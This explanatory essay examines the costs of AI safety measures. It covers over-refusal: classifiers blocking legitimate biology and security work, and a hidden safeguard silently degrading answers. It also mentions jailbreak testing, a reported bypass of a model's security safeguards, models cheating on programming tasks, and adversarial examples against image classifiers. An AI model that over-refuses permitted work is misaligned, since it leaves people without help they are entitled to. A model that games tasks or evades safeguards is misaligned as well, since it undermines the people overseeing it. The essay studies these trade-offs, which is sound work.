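One odd word could trigger such a simple formula, so during training the researchers average the scores over consecutive tokens. A token that scores 8 gives a probability of 99.97% on its own, but if the fifteen tokens before it score −4 each, the average is −3.25 and the probability drops to about 4%.

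In the final system, a probe checks all traffic, and a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. The probe and classifier work well together because they detect different signs of harm. This system uses over 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier, which was the most compute-intensive design, and about 27 times less than the original system. The last column below applies these ratios to the original overhead, but it is only a rough guide because the later systems protected different models.

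| System | Cost relative to the original | Approximate extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 1.00 | 23.7% |
| Exchange classifier | 1.50 | 36% |
| Small model, then large model | 0.28 | 7% |
| Final system with probes | 0.04 | 1% |

The final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic. This figure and the earlier 0.38 points measure different things, so the nearly eightfold difference between them is not a reliable measure of improvement. The 0.38 points is the increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, few enough for chance to matter. For the 0.05%, Anthropic ran the classifiers on real traffic without letting them block anything and counted what they would have blocked, including any requests that should have been blocked. The saving in computation is better established than the size of the fall in refusals.

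In over 1,700 hours of testing, the final system resisted attacks better than any of the others, and no tester found a way to get fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is one of the clearest cases of a safety cost shrinking without a loss of safety. But the classifiers covered only weapons capable of mass casualties, and few people have an innocent reason to ask for such detail about those.

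### The cost returns with Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with much broader classifiers. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model with some of the safeguards removed, and only selected organisations could use it. Earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it broadened them because it had become more worried about well-resourced groups and because its models had become better at real scientific work. Mythos 5 beat specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the shell of a virus used in gene therapy, a skill that could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

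In the system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had not reached the level at which it could help create novel biological or chemical weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

The classifiers therefore blocked almost all biology, most chemistry and a wide range of offensive computer-security tasks. They also covered distillation (training a rival model on Fable's answers) and work on building frontier language models. At first, users could not tell when the safeguard on AI development had made an answer worse. After what the software developer Simon Willison called a huge outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

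Fable 5 itself refused very few harmless requests, so the classifiers caused nearly all the new disruption to harmless use. Anthropic reduced this disruption with a fallback. When a classifier fired, Anthropic told the user and had the older Claude Opus 4.8 respond, so the user got an older model's answer instead of no answer.

Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions, but the rate for a particular user can be very different. If 4% of all sessions concern biology, and all of those but no others trigger a fallback, the average is 4%, yet a biologist never gets to use the new model at work. This is the drawback of Gooen's idea of concentrating the burden of safety measures on a few dangerous tasks.

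The safeguards also gave users less privacy. Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluation because it didn't want to hand over its private questions.

### What independent testers found

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, collected results from several outside organisations. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, but Fable 5 still came first.

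Fable 5's test scores could depend heavily on how testers counted blocked questions. Developers who used the model through its programming interface got a refusal on these questions unless they had switched on the fallback. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% with the fallback, which ranked second, and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure, which ranked 94th. The same change lowered its score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

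On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, the safeguards intervened in about 35% of cases. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6% on those where Opus 4.8 took over. The 5-point gap may overstate or understate the loss, because the diverted tasks may have been harder or easier than the rest.

False positives rose again within weeks. On 12 June the US government put export controls on both models, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's security safeguards. When Fable 5 returned on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported method in over 99% of cases. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says this classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

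This may not have added much safety. Anthropic found in its own tests that weaker models, including some from other companies, could find the same software flaws. The reported method had reached only what Anthropic calls the *safety margin*, a band of requests that are probably harmless but that the classifiers block anyway. When the margin is wide, a slightly misjudged request or a minor jailbreak still doesn't reach anything dangerous. But a wide margin also blocks more harmless requests, and Anthropic had made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier release.

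Many users believed that Fable 5 had become less intelligent, according to *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post by a developer who blogs as paddo (2026). An outside benchmarking firm then found that the model was the same, but that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

### From August to November

Anthropic then narrowed the classifiers in three steps. In August it rewrote the biology rules, describing harmless uses in detail with advice from outside experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* and Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describe the next two steps, which came with new versions of the model.

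| Date in 2026 | Reported fall in blocks | What the classifiers still blocked |
|---|---|---|
| August, Fable 5 | Biology: about 85% | Virology, toxicology, molecular design |
| September, Fable 5.1 | Security: about 60% per session in Claude Code, the company's coding tool | Penetration testing, writing exploits, searching compiled programs for flaws |
| November, Fable 5.2 | All subjects: about 55%; security: about 60%; biology: about 40% | Penetration testing, writing exploits, most biology research |

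Penetration testing means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of one.

If these falls compound, 100 biology blocks in June would have become 15 in August and 9 in November. For security, 100 blocks in July would have become 40 in September and 16 in November. The real figures could be quite different, since Anthropic measured the changes on different products and people's use of the models also changed. The security figures also start from the stricter July classifier, so part of the September fall may only have undone the July increase, and Anthropic didn't publish the size of that increase.

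Some of the improvement came from changing the rules. The September announcement's summary says that the security safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", but the details describe 60% fewer interventions of any kind. They also say that Fable 5.1 may now search for software vulnerabilities, which the earlier rules restricted. Anthropic argued in July that if many available models can find a flaw, Fable should be allowed to find it too, so that defenders can fix it. On this reasoning, a block becomes less useful as other models gain the same ability, and developers can remove it without building a better filter.

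The published figures don't include the miss rate, meaning the share of harmful requests that got through, before and after each change. In August, Anthropic said it had checked that the new biology classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but gave no miss rate. In September it reported finding no critical-severity jailbreak, which isn't a miss rate either. In November, according to Pogorelec, it said the safeguards were as robust as before. These claims may well be right, but the published block rates alone can't rule out that Anthropic gave up some safety to reduce blocks.

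The gap between Fable and Mythos is a better measure of how much safeguards still lower performance, because they are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. paddo interprets the 5.1-point difference as the performance lost to the security safeguards on tasks unrelated to attacks. For the November versions, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on Terminal-Bench-Science. Because the tests differ, these results don't show that the gap shrank. The 0.7-point difference is also well within the error margin of about 4 points that Anthropic gave for the science test in September.

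Even temporary costs can lose customers. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026) that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic had accepted this risk in June to release Fable 5 sooner. It says a narrower biology classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Much of the cost that later disappeared therefore came from releasing the model early.

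### When a researcher and an attacker send the same words

Better classifiers can't remove the rest of the cost, because legitimate and malicious users can send the same request. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A penetration tester tries to break in just as a criminal would. Anthropic writes that only the context separates the two cases: "who is doing the work, and under what authorization?"

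Suppose 100,000 people send exactly the same question about a virus, and 50 of them intend harm while the rest are researchers. A classifier that reads only the text has to give every request the same score. Blocking them all stops 50 attackers and 99,950 researchers. Blocking half at random stops 25 attackers and 49,975 researchers. Either way, the classifier blocks 1,999 researchers for each attacker, and more training can't change that ratio.

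If the 50 attackers instead ask for something that researchers never need, a classifier might catch 49 of them and wrongly block 1% of the other requests, or about 1,000. That is about 20 researchers blocked for each attacker caught. If better training reduces the rate of wrongful blocks to 0.1%, the number falls to about 2. The weapons classifiers of 2025 and 2026 mostly involved this easier problem, as did the August update that stopped blocking questions about symptoms and laboratory results.

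Whether to block an ambiguous question depends on what is at stake. Let p be the share of senders who intend harm, H the harm from helping one attacker, and L the loss from blocking one researcher. Blocking does more good than harm if:

H ÷ L > (1 − p) ÷ p

In the example, p is 0.0005, so the right-hand side is 1,999. Suppose an older model gives an attacker little that a search engine wouldn't, and H is only 100 times L. The developer should then let the model answer the question. If a newer model can guide the attacker through the difficult steps, H might be 10,000 times L, in which case the developer should block the question. The question, the people asking it and the filter's accuracy haven't changed, so a cost can return just because a model has become more capable, as Cotton-Barratt expected.

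A more capable model is also more useful to researchers, which raises L and makes blocking harder to justify. The fallback lowers L because the researcher still gets an answer from a good model. Partial answers, like those that safe-completion training rewards, also lower L, but less for an expert who needs the missing detail.

Developers can overcome the limit only by using information outside the request. An account's earlier requests may reveal a pattern, which is one reason Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days. But a patient attacker can imitate a researcher's habits as well as their wording, so the more direct solution is to find out who is asking.

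### Verified access

Under verified access, a developer checks who its users are and removes some safeguards for those it trusts. Anthropic started in June with existing partners that defend important software, and planned to add a small number of biologists. By September it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program, though Mythos 5.1 was still available only to a set of American organisations. In November, Anthropic invited organisations to apply for Mythos through that programme or a similar one for security (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

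Suppose the identity checks accept 90% of the researchers and 2% of the attackers. Then 89,955 researchers and 1 attacker get full answers, while 9,995 researchers and 49 attackers remain blocked. The checks reduce the number of blocked researchers by 90% and still block nearly all the attackers, which no filter could do from the question alone.

The burden has moved from the filter to the identity check, because researchers now have to apply, prove who they are and wait. The 10% who fail are more likely to be students, independent researchers or people in countries where the developer can't easily check their documents. The developer has to pay for the checks and keep them up to date, since an approved person may change jobs or lose control of an account. The one attacker who gets through faces weaker safeguards than before.

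A developer that can't check users' identities may have to block everyone. The June export controls applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended all users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for more than two weeks.

Verification also requires Mythos users to trust Anthropic, because they have to accept 30 days of data retention by default. Anthropic is introducing a system that keeps the records and runs the safety monitoring on the customer's own servers, which should reduce this burden for large companies.

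For some tasks, a developer can restrict the tool instead of vetting the user. Anthropic's business customers can use Mythos 5.2 without joining the security programme through Claude Security, a product that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks fixes. They can use the model to find flaws but don't get open-ended access to it. A virologist who needs help designing an experiment has no equivalent product and still has to apply for access.

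## Can safety work cost nothing or raise ability?

Classifiers and identity checks limit who can get dangerous knowledge out of a model that already has it. Developers can also keep that knowledge out of the training data, or choose rewards meant to improve both a model's conduct and its work. Researchers have claimed that some of these methods cost nothing and that others raise ability, the result Berg and colleagues hoped for.

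A claim of "no measurable cost" depends on the size of the test. If two equally able models each get about half the questions right, their scores will differ by less than this amount 95% of the time:

1.96 × √(0.5 ÷ n)

Here n is the number of questions. The margin is about 10 points on a test of 200 questions and 1.2 points on one of 14,000, roughly the size of MMLU, so a real loss smaller than this could go unnoticed. The margin shrinks if both models tend to miss the same questions. It grows if training the same model twice gives different results, and pretraining is so expensive that researchers rarely do it twice.

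### Removing dangerous text from the training data

Early filtering of training data reduced ability slightly but visibly. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried to remove hateful web pages. They wrote short hateful sentences, used a language model to calculate how likely each one was to follow a page's text, and dropped the page if one was likely enough. They also used a list of banned words.

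Models trained on the remaining text produced less toxic writing but predicted ordinary text slightly worse. In a separate test of the word list alone, a model with 128 million parameters scored 46.2% on Lambada, compared with 49.0% without filtering. Ngo and colleagues suspected that the tests rewarded toxicity, since 2.3% of the examples in one of them contained banned words. But removing such examples from Lambada only narrowed the gap from 2.8 points to 2.7. The likelihood method was also imprecise, as reviewers rated 9% of the pages it proposed to remove as harmful and 83% as harmless.

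Four years later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed a narrower subject, biology that could help someone build a weapon. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches each document for terms typical of the subject, such as "pathogen". EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post puts the list at about 6,000 terms. Documents with fewer than two of them, around 90% of the total, go straight into the training data.
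2. A small classifier reads the rest and removes those it judges to be about dangerous biology.

Running the classifier took about 0.83% of the computation used to train the model. But for the main pretraining text, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, which was 8.4% of the total. They used the classifier in only one version of the model, for the last 50 billion tokens. Every model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text to make up for what the filter had removed.

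The filtered models did no better than guessing on a version of the dangerous-biology test that prevents a model from comparing the answer options. They also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of dangerous text, while earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. This resistance matters most for models whose weights anyone can download, since a user can fine-tune away refusals and switch off classifiers.

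O'Brien and colleagues found no overall loss of ability outside biology. Their largest ability test covered 53 of MMLU's 57 subjects, so by the formula above it could have missed a loss of about one point. The other tests measured common sense and word prediction. None tested programming or long reasoning. O'Brien and colleagues also warn that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests don't detect.

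The filter cannot stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about dangerous biology. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of such text, blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract. The same weakness could be useful to a developer that keeps its weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users a model connected to a database of dual-use knowledge, so that a verified virologist, for example, could still get information that was filtered out of the model's training data.

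### Filtering in larger models

Anthropic tested a similar filter on its own models. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of models trained on equal amounts of text, one of them on text filtered to remove information about weapons of mass destruction. Filtering lowered the score on a test of weapons knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. The paper reports no significant loss in general knowledge, programming or prose.

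The weapons scores had a margin of error of 0.4 points either way. If the other tests were about as precise, a loss of half a point could easily have gone undetected. Chen and colleagues also chose this filter setting after trying several. Stricter settings mainly lowered scores in ordinary chemistry and biology, and the mathematics results were noisy, with losses at some settings and gains at others.

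Much of the harm to neighbouring subjects comes from discarding whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the targeted words and phrases and kept the text around them. As a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, they tried to make models ignorant of medicine but good at biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, became so bad at medical text that an unfiltered model could match it with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 for whole-document filtering. Both methods worked better as models grew. On multiple-choice tests, scores fell slightly in biology and not at all in more distant subjects.

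Filtering tokens also made refusals easier to teach. After the same refusal training, the largest token-filtered model refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered one, without refusing ordinary requests notably more often. The model trained on filtered documents refused medical questions and ordinary requests almost equally often. Rathi and Radford think a model can easily learn to refuse whatever looks unfamiliar, which would explain why their models could recognise medicine but struggled to distinguish its branches.

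Filtering also discards harmless data when the classifier mislabels it. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) points out that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the dangerous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was dangerous. The paper's alternative is to train on the dangerous text but let it change only a small reserved set of weights, which are set to zero at the end. In a small model trained on Wikipedia, this removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at the same level of general knowledge. However, the model needed about 6% more computation to reach that level, so extra training replaced part of the data loss.

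There is little evidence from the largest models. OpenAI's *gpt oss*, which describes two models with downloadable weights, reports that the company filtered trillions of tokens for hazardous biology, but its account of the training data doesn't measure what this cost. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers often omit from their model cards how much data they filtered or how much computation this took. The same paper asks whether models might learn dangerous skills from harmless text that passes the filters, a possibility that results from small models can't rule out.

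*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) fairly sums up the research as showing "no cost to performance on unrelated tasks", but the tasks that matter most are often related to what a filter is meant to remove. Defending a computer network takes much of the same knowledge as attacking one, and nobody has shown that a filter can remove the ability to attack while leaving the ability to defend intact.

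### Adding text about well-behaved AI

Filtering also seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). O'Brien and colleagues note that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. They suspect that a model can't provide a precise fact it never learned, but can behave badly without special knowledge.

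*Alignment Pretraining* therefore changed behaviour mainly by adding training text. It used language models to write millions of documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice, such as whether to deceive its developers, and takes the responsible option. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction, and often explained why the AI rejected the alternative. They made up about 1% of the training text of a model with 6.9 billion parameters.

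The researchers then asked each model to choose between a responsible and an irresponsible action in thousands of short scenarios. The ordinary model chose the irresponsible one 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents 9%. On scenarios that none of the documents covered, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Removing text about AI without adding any lowered the rates only to 31% and 22%, respectively. The benefit of the added documents lasted through later chat training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary chat model still chose the irresponsible action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the chat model with the added documents.

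These choices between two written options are far simpler than the situations an AI agent would face. The ability tests are more conventional, and they show a loss of ability. The table gives percentage scores after chat training. ARC Easy tests school science, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects.

| When the model saw the added documents | MMLU | ARC Easy | PIQA | GSM8K | Average of seven tests |
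|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 53 | 85 | 66 | 35 | 49 |
| Throughout training | 51 | 74 | 55 | 30 | 45 |
| In roughly the last tenth of training | 47 | 83 | 58 | 37 | 47 |
| In a short extra stage at the end | 47 | 83 | 63 | 36 | 47 |

The paper calls this a minimal safety tax and says that MMLU scores stayed largely consistent, but they fell by six points in both late versions, about five times the chance margin for a test of that size. ARC Easy and PIQA scores each fell by 11 points when the documents ran throughout training. The researchers trained each version only once, so they couldn't measure how much scores vary between runs. They also suggest that the ordinary text mix had been tuned to do well on several of these tests, in which case adding almost anything might have lowered the scores. The safety gain still came with some loss of ability, though the gain is much larger and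 a developer might gladly accept the exchange.

The extra stage at the end used a tenth as many added documents and gave most of the benefit. After chat training, the model made bad choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when pretraining included the documents throughout. A developer can therefore try the method on a finished base model without repeating pretraining.

### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

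The best-known claim that a safety measure raised a model's ability concerns mathematics. A developer can reward a model for a correct final answer (outcome supervision) or for each correct step (process supervision). If a solution contains two mistakes that cancel out, outcome supervision marks it as correct, while process supervision catches the first mistake.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a paper from OpenAI, compared training reward models on the correctness of each reasoning step with training them on the final answer alone. People labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions written by a version of GPT-4, stopping at the first error in each solution. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model that estimates the probability that each step is correct, and they multiplied the probabilities to score a whole solution. A six-step solution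 scores 0.53 if every step is given 90%, but 0.23 if five steps are given 95% and the sixth 30%.

The language model then wrote many solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one it scored highest. With step labels, the chosen solution was right on 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain over outcome supervision at about 8%. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the reward model scored 72.9% with step labels and 63.8% with outcome supervision. On a test that small, a difference of up to about 9 points could arise by chance, so the exam result alone would be weak evidence.

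The two reward models had also learned from different solutions, so the researchers repeated the comparison with smaller models. This time they used the same solutions for both methods, and the large reward model replaced human labellers. Process supervision did better with every amount of data they tried, which makes the gain in ability convincing.

Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision "in fact incurs a negative alignment tax". They argued that it is safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved and can follow, while a model rewarded only for results may learn to cheat. They showed a real gain in ability but didn't test the safety claim. They measured only how often the chosen answers were right, and they never used the rewards to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment couldn't show whether that model's reasoning would become more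 honest.

The gain was also measured per solution, not per dollar. A computer can check the final answers in MATH for almost nothing, while people had to label the steps. An earlier study of school mathematics had found process and outcome supervision about equally accurate. Lightman and colleagues attributed this to the earlier study having fewer step labels, and their own results suggested that a little process supervision is worth about as much as a lot of outcome supervision.

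In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek listed models that reward each reasoning step among its unsuccessful attempts. It trained the model's reasoning on final answers instead, which are easier to check. A developer could evidently build a strong reasoning model without rewarding each step, which weakens Berg's suggestion that such rewards explain o1's gains. The safety measure also lost its advantage in ability here because the alternative improved.

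Step checking still has uses. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) describes a search system in which a checker that doesn't know the correct answer verifies the arithmetic and the origin of citations while the model is answering. SAVeR² rewards a model's reasoning about risk as well as its answer. Neither shows that rewarding every step is again the best way to train a model to reason.

### Rewarding honesty and caution

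The strongest evidence for a true gain comes from OpenAI. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) lists fifteen desirable traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. A language model invented realistic conversations to test them. In one, a warehouse manager wants to update the software of 620 working robots within 50 minutes so their lights look brighter for a visiting VIP. A good answer avoids the update or limits it to a few robots that are charging.

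The researchers replaced 5% of the data in an ordinary reinforcement learning run with these conversations and rewarded answers that showed the traits. The baseline model started from the same point and used the same amount of computation, all on ordinary data. This comparison largely meets the objection that the money might have raised ability more if spent elsewhere, though it leaves out the cost of creating the conversations.

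The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of safety and benefit to users, including tests of deception, cheating on programming tasks and medical advice. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 of them, and three tests showed a significant decline. Jagadeesh and colleagues also measured general ability:

| Test | Baseline | Trait-trained | Difference in points (95% interval) |
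|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 71.5% | 76.2% | +4.7 (+2.2 to +7.1) |
| HMMT, competition mathematics | 66.2% | 71.0% | +4.8 (−1.1 to +10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro, software engineering | 23.4% | 30.5% | +7.1 (+4.8 to +9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4% | 17.6% | +1.2 (−3.5 to +5.9) |

The gains in science and software engineering are too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. Mathematics and instruction following show no measurable loss, though the intervals include losses of up to about 1 point in mathematics and 3.5 in instruction following. As with the pretraining studies, the intervals don't appear to account for variation between training runs, so a second pair of models could give somewhat different figures.

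Bai and colleagues saw a similar gain in programming, but only in a before-and-after comparison. In the comparison discussed here, both models received the same amount of reinforcement learning, which makes the gain harder to dismiss.

The researchers trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. It showed no significant improvement on ten tests of safety and health, so the trait rewards produced the safety gains. It's less clear why ability rose, because that comparison didn't cover science or software engineering. The new conversations themselves might have helped there, or a model that cheats less on programming tasks might solve more of them. In a separate run that rewarded good behaviour only in conversations about health, the model's score for not cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

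The trait-trained model also refused more often. In everyday conversations, it refused 2.7% of the time, compared with 1.5% for the baseline, or 12 more refusals per 1,000 conversations. On the safety tests, its refusal rate was 23.9%, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. Refusing more doesn't explain most of the safety gains, because the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when only questions that both models answered were counted. But the gains in science and software engineering don't make up for the extra refusals for the users who get them.

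## What robust image recognition shows about a trade-off said to be unavoidable

Researchers have also claimed the opposite, that a safety measure must reduce ability however good the methods become. The best-known case is image recognition, where a 2018 proof seemed to show that a classifier can't be both highly accurate and hard to fool. Researchers have measured this trade-off on the same collection of small photographs ever since, which makes it the longest record of ability lost to a safety measure. The loss of accuracy has shrunk a good deal but hasn't disappeared.

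### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to a class, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. The attacker calculates which way to change each pixel to most increase the classifier's error, then changes many pixels at once, each by so little that a person may not notice any difference.

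Most of the results below come from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures and 10,000 test pictures in ten classes. In the standard attack, the attacker can change each colour value (on a scale from 0 to 255) by at most 8. Ordinary accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Researchers cannot try every permitted change, so they use the strongest attacks they know. As *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out, published figures for robust accuracy are therefore upper bounds.

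The main defence is adversarial training. At every step, the developer attacks the current network, then adjusts its weights so that it classifies the attacked pictures correctly. In symbols, the developer looks for weights that minimise:

average over training pictures of [largest loss(picture + change) over all permitted changes]

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that defending a model by training it against the usual ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute per step as ordinary training.

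Training a network against attacks also lowers its accuracy on unaltered pictures. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. Their ordinary network classified 92.2% of unaltered pictures correctly. The table compares it with networks trained against attacks of different sizes.

| Largest permitted change | Robust accuracy, ordinary network | Robust accuracy, adversarially trained | Ordinary accuracy, adversarially trained |
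|---|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 1.0% | 69.9% | 89.6% |
| 4 levels | 0.1% | 57.8% | 86.5% |
| 8 levels | 0.0% | 41.9% | 79.6% |

Protecting the network against the largest attack lowered its ordinary accuracy by 12.6 points. When the researchers trained on a mixture of attacked and unaltered pictures, ordinary accuracy rose to 84.7% but robust accuracy fell to 37.6%, so the mixture exchanged one kind of accuracy for the other without improving the trade-off.

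### Why high accuracy can force low robustness

Tsipras and colleagues then proved that for some data, no training method can avoid the trade-off. They invented a task with two classes, labelled +1 and −1, in which each example has two kinds of feature:

- One strong feature equals the label with probability p, say 0.95, and otherwise has the opposite sign.
- Each of d weak features is a random number with a variance of 1, centred on +η for class +1 and on −η for class −1, where η is small.

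Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η is 0.03. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But averaging all of them cancels most of the noise, leaving a standard deviation of 0.01. The average is centred three standard deviations from zero, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

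An attacker who can shift every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move the centre of the weak features from +0.03 to −0.03, making them look exactly like those of the other class. The strong feature is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 is far too small to reverse its sign.

Let a be the classifier's error rate on unattacked examples whose strong feature is right, and b its error rate on those whose strong feature is wrong. Then:

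ordinary error = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Consider an attacked +1 example whose strong feature is right. The classifier receives a strong feature of +1 and weak features typical of class −1. It would receive the same thing from an unattacked −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. It can't tell the two apart, so it gets the attacked example right only as often as it gets the other one wrong, which is b. By the same reasoning, it gets attacked examples with a wrong strong feature right at rate a. Therefore:

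robust accuracy = p × b + (1 − p) × a

A classifier needs a low b to be accurate but a high b to be robust. If its ordinary error is δ, its robust accuracy is at most δ × p ÷ (1 − p), or 19δ when p is 0.95.

For example, the strong feature might be right in 950 of 1,000 cases and wrong in 50. A classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy makes ten mistakes. It does best under attack if all ten fall among the 50, so that it misclassifies 20% of those and none of the 950. Under attack it then gets 20% of the 950 right and none of the 50, for a robust accuracy of 19%. If it makes 40 mistakes instead, its ordinary accuracy is 96% and its robust accuracy can reach 76%. A classifier that ignores the weak features scores 95% on both measures. More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the data themselves.

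### Are real photographs like that?

The proof is valid, but it applies only where an attacker can make one class look like another. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested whether this was possible in four real image datasets. They measured the distance between two pictures as the largest difference in any single colour value. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training pictures from different classes were about 54 levels apart, while an attacker may change each value by only up to 8 levels. The other datasets gave similar results after the researchers excluded a handful of duplicated or very noisy pictures.

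With gaps this wide, a classifier could in principle be perfect by assigning each picture to the class of the nearest genuine picture. An attacked picture of a cat is at most 8 levels from a genuine cat picture and at least 46 from any genuine dog picture, so the classifier still labels it a cat. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification.

However, this classifier would need access to every genuine picture of a cat, including those outside its training set. A new photograph of a cat might be closer to a picture of a dog in the training set than to any of the cat pictures. The result therefore shows that a robust and accurate classifier can exist, but not that anyone can train one from 50,000 pictures.

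Yang and colleagues' results suggest that learning is the difficult part. After adversarial training, a network classified about 93% of the attacked training pictures correctly but only 44% of the attacked test pictures, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new pictures. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes the problem to robust classifiers' failure to generalise and stresses the amount of training data.

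Dropout, a common remedy for poor generalisation, improved both ordinary and robust accuracy. It randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one part. On photographs of house numbers, adding dropout to one form of adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. A network trained with dropout but without adversarial training still had higher ordinary accuracy, at 96.7%.

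A newer theorem also limits how large the trade-off has to be. In *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) consider two-class problems and classifiers flexible enough to draw any boundary between the classes. They prove that robustness moves this boundary away from the ideal one by at most an amount proportional to the size of the attack, or to its square root if the ideal boundary is less regular. This limit on distance can't be converted directly into a number of misclassified photographs.

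### How much of the cost came from too little data

An earlier theorem had already suggested that robust classifiers need more examples than ordinary ones. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, restate it for a simple model in which n₀ examples are enough for useful ordinary accuracy. Apart from constant and logarithmic factors, robust accuracy requires more by a factor of:

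ε² × √(d ÷ n₀)

Here ε is the size of the attack and d is the number of dimensions in each example. If d grows a hundredfold and the other quantities stay the same, the factor grows tenfold.

Carmon and colleagues showed that the extra examples don't need labels, which are the expensive part. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 similar pictures from the internet, and then ran adversarial training on both sets of pictures. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently found that unlabelled pictures gave over 95% of the improvement that labelled ones did.

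Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, measured how this method affected ordinary accuracy. Their comparison includes the fair baseline, an ordinary network that also received the extra pictures:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
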